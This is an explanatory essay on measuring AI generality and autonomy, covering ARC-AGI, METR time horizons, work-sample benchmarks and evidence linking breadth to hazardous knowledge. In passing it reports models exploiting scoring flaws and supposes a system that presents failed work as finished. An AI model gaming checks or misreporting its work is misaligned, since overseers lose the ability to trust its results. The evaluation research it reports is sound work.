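Suppose Carla also needs only 20 games, but she has played a very similar game for years and so starts with 220 units of prior knowledge. Her efficiency is 120 ÷ (220 + 20) = 0.5, slightly below Ben's. Someone who counted only practice games would rate her as highly as Asha. Testers of AI models risk the same mistake, because they can count what a model does during a test but usually can't inspect what it learned in training.

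Chollet defined these quantities using the length of the shortest computer programs that solve a task, and nobody can calculate those lengths exactly for a real model. Test designers therefore try to control the quantities by choosing tasks that need only knowledge everyone has and by limiting or counting the practice.

### Puzzles with a few examples

Chollet published his first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the only prior knowledge needed is of basic ideas about objects, shapes and space.

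ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded in 2024, now runs the tests. It launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 with the same format but rules that take more steps to work out. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. At the launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported that at least two people had solved each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, while language models without extended reasoning scored 0%.

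Language models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 for years. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), noted that scores had risen only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet saw these results as a sign of a new ability to adapt, although OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles.

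ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are now close to saturated. In late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed ten models at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. In the official tests, a model gets the puzzle and returns a grid, without a scaffold or tools. The cost per task is low. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 at its high setting scored 92.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at $1.04 per task and about 72% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.74 per task.

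### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games: 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so fast reflexes don't help.

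To win, a player has to experiment, work out how the game responds, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. The first level is easy, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both with no more than half the code that two separate programs would need.

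The score counts experience directly, as the number of actions. For each level that a model completes,

level score = (human baseline ÷ model's actions)²

If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action. Later levels have more weight, so in a game with five levels the first counts for 1/15 of the total and the last for 5/15. A model earns a small bonus on levels where it beats the baseline, but its score for a game can't exceed 100%.

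The total combines how far a model gets with how few actions it uses. A model that finishes all five levels with twice the baseline number of actions gets 25%. One that finishes only the first three, using exactly the baseline number, gets 6/15, or 40%. Someone who mainly wants to know whether a model can work out the whole game would prefer the first model.

### The human baseline

ARC Prize brought members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco, where ten people tried each game. They had no training and received at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. In all, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and the median attempt took 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize considered a game for the final set only if at least two people had solved every level.

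ARC Prize often states that people can solve 100% of the games. This means that a few people solved each game, but a typical person would not solve them all. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so those who gave up don't affect the baseline. On a hard final level, the baseline could depend on just two people.

A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is well above ordinary human performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Action counts don't show how people learn. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) provides recordings of players thinking aloud, so that others can match each guess about the rules to the moves that led to it.

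### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. These are some of the scores from autumn 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
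| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, score almost the same on the puzzles but 70 points apart on the games. The ability to infer a rule from a few examples is evidently a poor predictor of the ability to learn by trial and error, at least outside the very best models.

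GPT-6 Astra was the first model to come close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3, in September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, in its best runs at the maximum setting the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

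### How memory affects the score

GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came mostly from the scaffold, in particular from how much of its earlier work the model could use at each move.

ARC Prize's standard scaffold gives every company's model the same simple interface. After GPT-5.6 Sol did badly, OpenAI's researchers found that the scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and brief visible notes. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history can hold only about 42 pictures, while a person takes about 50 actions to finish the sixth level of one public game.

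The researchers then kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old messages instead of deleting them, a method called compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. ARC Prize replied that it uses standard settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize has since added a second official condition, the Provider Adapter, which lets a model use its developer's memory features.

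These are GPT-6 Astra's results on the 55 semi-private games at three of its six reasoning settings:

| Reasoning setting | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The score rose by more than 60 points even with reasoning switched off, when there should be little private reasoning to keep. Much of the improvement therefore presumably comes from retaining or summarising the history of the game.

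Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher score to the scaffold, or harness. That fairly describes the 37-point difference, but the Provider Adapter contains no hints about the games. It puts the model in a position closer to that of the human testers, who could remember their thoughts between moves. The standard condition is more useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms. The results page doesn't list the condition for each score, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, so the other scores near 100% probably come from that condition too.

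The best result cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. All of GPT-6 Astra's runs exceeded the $10,000 limit per run in ARC Prize's testing policy. Under that policy, each test is run only once, so differences of a point or two between models near the top mean little.

### Scaffolds built for the games

Other scaffolds supply a strategy as well as memory. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Schema, which has the model write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. Using Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with unchanged weights, Schema scored 98.98% on the public games. Opus 4.8 had scored 4.9% on the same games in ARC Prize's test. The researchers used the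 stronger model to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, so a single attempt would probably score lower.

One cheaper version is a scaffold called Tycho, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists at 100% on the public games for $2,986, or about $119 per game. ARC Prize doesn't check entries on this leaderboard by default, and it keeps scores on public games off its official list. To show why it excludes those scores, it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying people's moves.

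Scaffolds of this kind can contain a lot of their designers' own problem solving. ARC Prize had researchers build scaffolds around three public games and then tried them on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without that scaffold. A test of the model's adaptability has to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, even though a customer may not care which one produced a good result.

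### Repeated attempts and long documents

ARC-AGI-3 also involves learning from failure, because a player who loses must restart the level. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026) explains that a restart counts as an action and never returns the player to an earlier level. A failed attempt therefore lowers the score but can reveal a rule, if the scaffold keeps a record of it. The final score doesn't separate quick understanding from improvement over several attempts. To measure improvement alone, a tester would have to give a model the same unfamiliar task several times, with and without its notes, and compare the results.

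Some tasks have very long instructions. Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues tested models on such a task in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023). They asked models to translate to and from Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web, using material from a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by comparing its short strings of characters with those of a reference translation. The best model results were 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

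Those scores are far out of date, since current models can take in much longer documents, but the design remains useful because the language is real and a model is very unlikely to have learned it in training. However, Aycock and colleagues (2024) found in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* that nearly all the benefit came from the book's example sentences and hardly any from its explanations. A good translation score may therefore show that a model can learn from examples, although the test appears to measure learning from instructions.

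### New to the tester, familiar to the model

Test designers can't be sure that a task they have just invented is new to a model, because they don't know what the model saw in training. The simplest problem is contamination, where the test items themselves are in the training data. A model may also have trained on so many similar items that it hardly has to adapt to a new one.

The ARC Prize Foundation thinks models were trained on puzzles similar to those in its first two tests. A developer can have a model invent such puzzles, solve them and check the answers automatically, then train it on the successful reasoning and repeat. Millions of these puzzles could cover most of the rules a test designer might think of.

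The foundation's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt presented the puzzles as grids of numbers, without naming the test or explaining which colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as the ARC tests do. This is strong evidence that the model had trained on ARC material. It doesn't show how much of the model's score came from that training, or whether Google meant to raise the score.

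Keeping the items private protects against memorising the answers, but less well when a company has to process the items to run its model. ARC Prize requires these companies to agree not to retain the data, but acknowledges that some may leak over time. Privacy also doesn't stop a developer from preparing for private items that follow the same patterns as the public ones. For this reason, ARC Prize deliberately made the private games different from the public ones.

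ARC Prize also compares scores on the two sets to look for signs of overfitting, but this requires knowing which set is harder, and its statements about that conflict. Its April 2026 paper describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, while its current testing policy describes them as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. This gap is unsurprising if the public games are easier, but if they are harder, it could mean that the model had trained on them or on material about them.

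A program can generate new items for every test, for example by changing the layout of a maze, so that no answer exists in advance. But every item follows the generator's rules, and a developer who has the generator or can imitate it can produce unlimited practice material. ARC Prize has people design its games, which gives more variety but takes much longer.

Testers can also use tasks that appeared after a model's training data ends. OpenAI's researchers report that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model can't have memorised that challenge, but the game is a sequel and players had written a great deal about the first one, so the model may have started out more like Carla than Asha. The researchers also report that it finished *Pokémon FireRed*, which is weaker evidence because guides to that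 game have been online for about twenty years. Any recent task becomes less useful for testing later models, since their training data may include it.

### Two explanations for the rapid gains

Scores may have risen from under 1% to 100% because models became much better at learning unfamiliar tasks. GPT-6 Astra did well on private games made to differ from the public ones. In its notes, it used a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. When ARC Prize let it write code, it built new tools as it needed them. In a maze game, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for predicting where guards would go.

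Claude Opus 4.6 was already available when ARC Prize released the full set of games, yet with a suitable scaffold it could nearly master one of them. At least some of the ability was there before developers had much chance to train on the games, and the early scores were low partly because of the limits on memory.

The other explanation is that developers trained their models on similar games. They had a reason to, because four leading companies were reporting ARC-AGI scores in their model cards by 2025, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The signs of ARC material in Gemini 3's training make this explanation more plausible. So does the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on the new games, which one would expect if its skill with the puzzles had come from practice on puzzles. The poor memory settings explain part of that gap but probably not all of it, since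 the model scored only 38.3% on the public games with better settings.

Neither GPT-6 Astra's notes and tools nor the action count shows which of the two explanations is right. A model could have learned to produce such notes and tools by practising on thousands of imitation games, and the action count, in Chollet's terms, measures experience during the test but leaves out prior knowledge. People also bring prior knowledge, often including years of video games, but nobody trained them on imitations of this test.

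The evidence fits a mixture of the two. Practice on similar games may have taught models a general method of exploring, guessing rules and checking them, which is a real form of adaptability to the extent that it works on other kinds of task. That extent is uncertain, because the ARC-AGI-3 games are all small and predictable and have a definite way to win. A better test would be to give models an unfamiliar kind of task and record their first scores, using models that finished training before anyone published the format and allowing the memory features people normally use.

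## How much a model can do without human help

Adaptability and autonomy are easy to confuse because a good human assistant has both. Suppose a program matches supplier invoices with orders. It is autonomous because it runs for days with nobody watching, but it is hardly adaptable, because a developer has to rewrite part of it when a supplier changes its invoice layout. Now suppose a hospital clerk shows a language model two completed copies of a new form, and the model fills in the third correctly. The model learns quickly but has little autonomy, because the clerk has to open each patient's record, paste it into the chat window, check the answer and file the form.

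Researchers measure a model's autonomy by how much work it can finish after a single instruction, usually expressed as the time a person would need to do the same work. Hours of unattended running are a poor measure because an invoice-processing program would score higher than most frontier models.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes to do it, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether the model succeeded at each one.

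METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task's length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average but don't know the project, so a "two-hour task" is one that a newly hired freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

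The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

p = σ(β × log₂(h ÷ t))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ). It equals 50% when x is 0, which happens when t equals h. Fitting the curve means finding the h and β that best match the results.

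Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of each of four lengths. A curve with h = 4 hours and β = 0.6 fits these made-up results closely:

| Human working time | Tasks completed | Curve's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 of 10 | 92% |
| 1 hour | 8 of 10 | 77% |
| 4 hours | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 2 of 10 | 23% |

METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, which would be about 48 minutes for this model. A model with a four-hour horizon can therefore still fail one in five tasks that take less than an hour, which matters if nobody is there to notice the failures.

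The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model works on them. METR notes that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model also doesn't have an even chance of completing every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

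METR also doesn't count a collection of short tasks as one long task. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split the work. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

### From five hours to a working week

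At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured time horizon, about five hours. In January, Cotra predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who had since joined METR, concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast was much too low.

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks hard enough to find the model's limit. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January take a person eight hours or more. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

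On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, but they fit the earlier ones. At that rate, a horizon of 12 hours in February would grow to about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra.

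The rate of growth is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) is an independent rerun of METR's calculations that allows for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

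METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The assumption holds fairly well outside that range, at least up to the longest tasks Fithian tested, so the objection applies more to earlier growth than to the latest doublings.

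### How much shorter the horizon is elsewhere

A model that can do a working week of software tasks can't necessarily do a working week of other tasks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. When it compared nine benchmarks in 2025, it found similar exponential growth in most fields, but the horizons differed by a factor of over 100. Models could do an hour or more of work on many coding and reasoning tests but only about two minutes on tests of operating a computer through its screen. Poor tools may have caused some of that gap, and models have since become much better at using computers.

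Work that depends on judgement is also harder for models, even within AI research. In one task in the November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can easily use reinforcement learning when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but not when success is vague or takes months to become clear. METR (2026) considers Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks but, with some uncertainty, thinks it is unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

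Data from inside AI companies also suggest shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). If 46% is typical of tasks of that length, the 50% horizon for this work is around two to four hours, perhaps a tenth of METR's latest figure.

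Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the gap look much larger by using the 80% horizon. Naam compares the companies' data with METR horizons extrapolated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

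The 80% horizon is an unreliable basis for this comparison because researchers give agents some requests that are vague or turn out to be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If those made up more than a fifth of requests at every length, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. METR's tasks are well specified by design, but real assignments are often vague, and an employee would be expected to ask what was meant or report that the job couldn't be done. So the internal figures are probably a better guide to how much supervision agents need at work, and METR's to how difficult a problem they can solve.

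### Tests on samples of paid work

Another approach is to collect real work from many occupations and see how much of it a model can do. This measures breadth and autonomy together. It usually requires several modalities, because workers produce spreadsheets, drawings and recordings as well as text.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI built *GDPval* (2025) from 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, including nursing, law, engineering and film editing. The occupations come from nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US economic output. Professionals averaging 14 years of experience wrote the tasks from their own work. A task takes an expert about seven hours. The task files include documents, slides, spreadsheets, diagrams, photographs, audio, video and engineering designs. Other experts in the same occupation compare the model's result with a professional's, without knowing which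 is which. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in 23 categories such as architecture, game development, animation and data analysis. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, met this standard on six of the 240 projects (2.5%).

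Agents of the same generation matched professionals almost half the time on GDPval and nearly always failed on the Remote Labor Index. The Remote Labor Index has longer projects and more video, audio and 3D models, and one corrupted file can make a whole project unacceptable. GDPval gives the model a precise request and the relevant context, and its experts compare results, so they can prefer one that is imperfect. GDPval is a good test of the range of work a model can do, while the Remote Labor Index is closer to a test of doing a whole job unaided. Both sets of scores are about a year old, so they are more informative about the tests than about current models.

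More recently, Epoch AI tested models on its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks given to six models, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, as Epoch's staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65% on the grading rubric. The newer models that Hong tested also fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. An average score overstates autonomy, because a model can satisfy two thirds of the criteria and still leave work that somebody has to finish. The test also covers a narrow range, with only 11 tasks from one research organisation.

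The choice of tasks affects whether such tests measure breadth. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think GDPval is wrong to choose occupations by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are very uneven and many tasks can't justify the price of a frontier model. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and finance, and deliberately omits government and real estate. That makes sense for tracking the frontier, but a high score on these fields is weaker evidence that a model can do a wide range of work. Even within these fields, the top model overall, GPT-6.2 Astra, did badly at software engineering.

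### Choosing experiments

AI research is a special case because models that can do it may speed up their own development. It involves both deciding which experiments are worth running and carrying them out, and an ordinary test of autonomy measures the two together. A test could separate them by having each model design experiments and draw conclusions while the same coding agent runs all the experiments. Differences between models would then come from their choices and reasoning rather than their programming skill.

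Even such a test wouldn't cover all the judgement that research requires, because a model could be good at directing experiments toward a given goal and still be poor at choosing the goal. A model can use the result of each experiment to choose the next one. But the value of a new AI evaluation depends on what researchers need to know, and a model gets little feedback on that while designing one. This may partly explain why METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

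### The model and its scaffold

Each of these scores measures a model together with its tools, scaffold and budget. For example, GPT-6 Astra did much better on unfamiliar games with the same weights when its scaffold kept more of its earlier work. METR chooses a scaffold for each model by testing on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the main test with limits on time and tokens. Staff also look for runs in which the model got credit by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct those scores. The 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 therefore depends on the scaffold METR chose, and a better scaffold might give a longer horizon.

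Evaluators can use the same scaffold for every model or look for the best one for each. Lassiter and Bent describe the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs nine benchmarks in one standard framework so that differences in scaffolding and cost don't distort the comparison. A standard scaffold suits ranking models. To find the most a model could do, evaluators have to adapt the scaffold to it, as METR does, and they can never be sure that no better scaffold exists.

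Autonomy is awkward to account for in rules that classify the model alone. The EU AI Act includes "varying levels of autonomy" in its definition of an AI system but doesn't mention autonomy in its definition of a general-purpose AI model. Burden and colleagues point out that a language model without any interface is an "inert matrix", because nobody can give it instructions. They argue that it makes sense to test a model inside larger systems, since the law defines general-purpose models partly by their potential to become part of many systems. They leave open how far a regulator should go in doing so.

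A regulator that tested models without tools would miss most of what they can do in products. If it allowed any tools, a small company could change the apparent status of another company's model by building a clever scaffold. A fixed reference scaffold with a browser, memory and the ability to run code would avoid both problems for a while, but the regulator would have to update it regularly as scaffolds improved. The regulator would also have to try stronger scaffolds itself, because developers who want a low score have no reason to. The choice matters because the European Commission thinks autonomy or tool use can be decisive in designating a model.

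### Levels of autonomy and generality

Some researchers have proposed levels that would let regulators describe a system without relying on a single benchmark. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, ranks AI performance against that of skilled adults. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, and "expert" means in the top tenth. The paper ranks autonomy separately, by the role people give the AI: tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or agent. It has only two categories for generality, narrow and general.

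Two categories are too few for many real systems. A protein model that people have adapted to several problems in biology is broader than a chess program and much narrower than GPT-6 Astra, but it has to share a category with one of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality from a single task to the full range of human cognitive work. They also grade autonomy, from none, where the system depends entirely on people, to full, where it can act without any oversight. Their other two scales are efficacy (how much the system can affect its surroundings) and goal complexity.

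The four grades form an "agentic profile". The invoice program would rank fairly high in autonomy and very low in generality, and the model in the hospital clerk's chat window would be the reverse. If the hospital gave that model access to its records and let it file forms, its autonomy would rise while its generality stayed about the same. This change would show up in the profile, which covers the whole system, but not in a classification based only on the model's weights.

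The levels don't come with a test for assigning systems to them, and time horizons only partly fill this gap. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours can do a week's work on its own about half the time, but someone has to check whether it succeeded. Two systems with the same horizon could therefore belong at different levels of autonomy if one reliably reports its failures and the other presents failed work as finished.

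## Why breadth is taken as a sign of risk

The measures described so far, such as ability profiles and time horizons, show what a model can do but do not measure harm. Regulators want such measures partly because they expect broader models to be more dangerous. The argument has four premises. A model that is competent at many tasks is probably competent at some harmful ones. People can adapt it to uses that nobody tested before its release. When many companies build products on it, a fault in the model affects all of them. Each added modality may also allow some harm that text alone does not.

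Someone could accept any one of these premises and reject the rest, and the evidence for them is uneven. Most of it comes from biology, chemistry and computer security, where a lot of knowledge is "dual-use", meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses.

### Competence at harmful tasks

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a common test of hazardous knowledge with roughly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The experts who wrote the questions left out sensitive information and asked about closely related topics instead, so the test measures hazardous knowledge only indirectly.

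In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether more generally capable models score higher on WMDP. They collected results for 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and used the first principal component, which accounted for 70.8% of the variance, as a measure of general capability. They then used Spearman's correlation (1 for an identical order, 0 for no relationship) to compare the models' ranking by general capability with their ranking by WMDP score. They repeated the comparison with training compute in place of general capability for the 21 models where they had a compute estimate.

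| WMDP subject | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

Ren and colleagues report these correlations as negative because they count a low WMDP score as safer. The tests of hazardous knowledge correlate with general capability about as strongly as the 12 benchmarks that define it. If one component explains 70.8% of the variance in those benchmarks, a typical benchmark has a correlation of about √0.708, or 0.84, with that component.

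Even a model with a narrower purpose picks up this knowledge. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares CWM, a programming model, with three other open models. CWM came last in both biology and chemistry, but it answered 78.1% of the biology questions and 64.6% of the chemistry questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Llama 4 Maverick, the best of the four, got 86.4% and 76.5%.

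The correlations are limited evidence. The 26 models ranged from one with half a billion weights to some of the largest open models of early 2024, and almost any test of knowledge would put models that different in roughly the same order. Small samples can also mislead. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the correlation between one benchmark for the safety of AI agents and MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with twenty. A sample of 26 is more reliable than one of nine, but models from the same family resemble each other, so the 26 aren't independent cases.

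A more basic problem is that Ren and colleagues measured how high models score across many tasks, not how evenly their competence is spread. A model that can answer only the easiest questions in every field has maximum generality by Hernández-Orallo's measure, but it would not help someone planning a poisoning. The evidence therefore links hazardous knowledge to high general capability, but doesn't show that breadth helps predict such knowledge once the level of capability is known.

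### Leading models compared with each other

The link is looser among models of similar strength. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, a model from the company Reflection, with 12 other open-weight models, which are models whose weights anyone can download. These are Beam's results on six biology tests:

| Test | Beam's rank out of 13 | Beam | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 8 | 48.5% | 59.3% |
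| Advanced biology problems | 8 | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| Virology (text questions only) | tied for 3 | 52.0% | 56.4% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 1 | 61.0% | 61.0% |
| Designing DNA fragments | 11 | 82.1% | 100% |
| Getting DNA orders past safety screening | 11 | 27.9% | 46.2% |

Beam came first on the pathogen test, but a regulator who judged it by its general biology would expect it to place in the middle of the group. Some of this difference is noise, since only one point separated the top five models on the pathogen test. The gap between Beam's knowledge of pathogens and its ability to carry out a task with DNA sequences is larger than that, and it is reassuring because Beam did worse on the task.

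Amazon found a similar gap in cybersecurity. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that the new model improved on its predecessor in computer security knowledge but not in practical hacking challenges. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* also reports mixed results. Grok 4.6 scored 90.1% on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, up from 83.2% for Grok 4.5, but slipped by a point or two in biology and chemistry, where there was little room left to improve.

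General and hazardous abilities have risen together over several generations of models. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 general models released between November 2022 and April 2025, and the best score on a set of difficult virology questions more than quadrupled over that time. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra set new records in science, professional work and computer use, and scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026), it is the first OpenAI model to cross the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups that want to cause biological or chemical harm.

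Ability is also different from inclination. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested how readily models use dangerous tools when they have the chance, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality, as rated by users, and its safety. A more capable model can do more damage if it misbehaves or someone misuses it, but its capability barely predicts how likely it is to misbehave.

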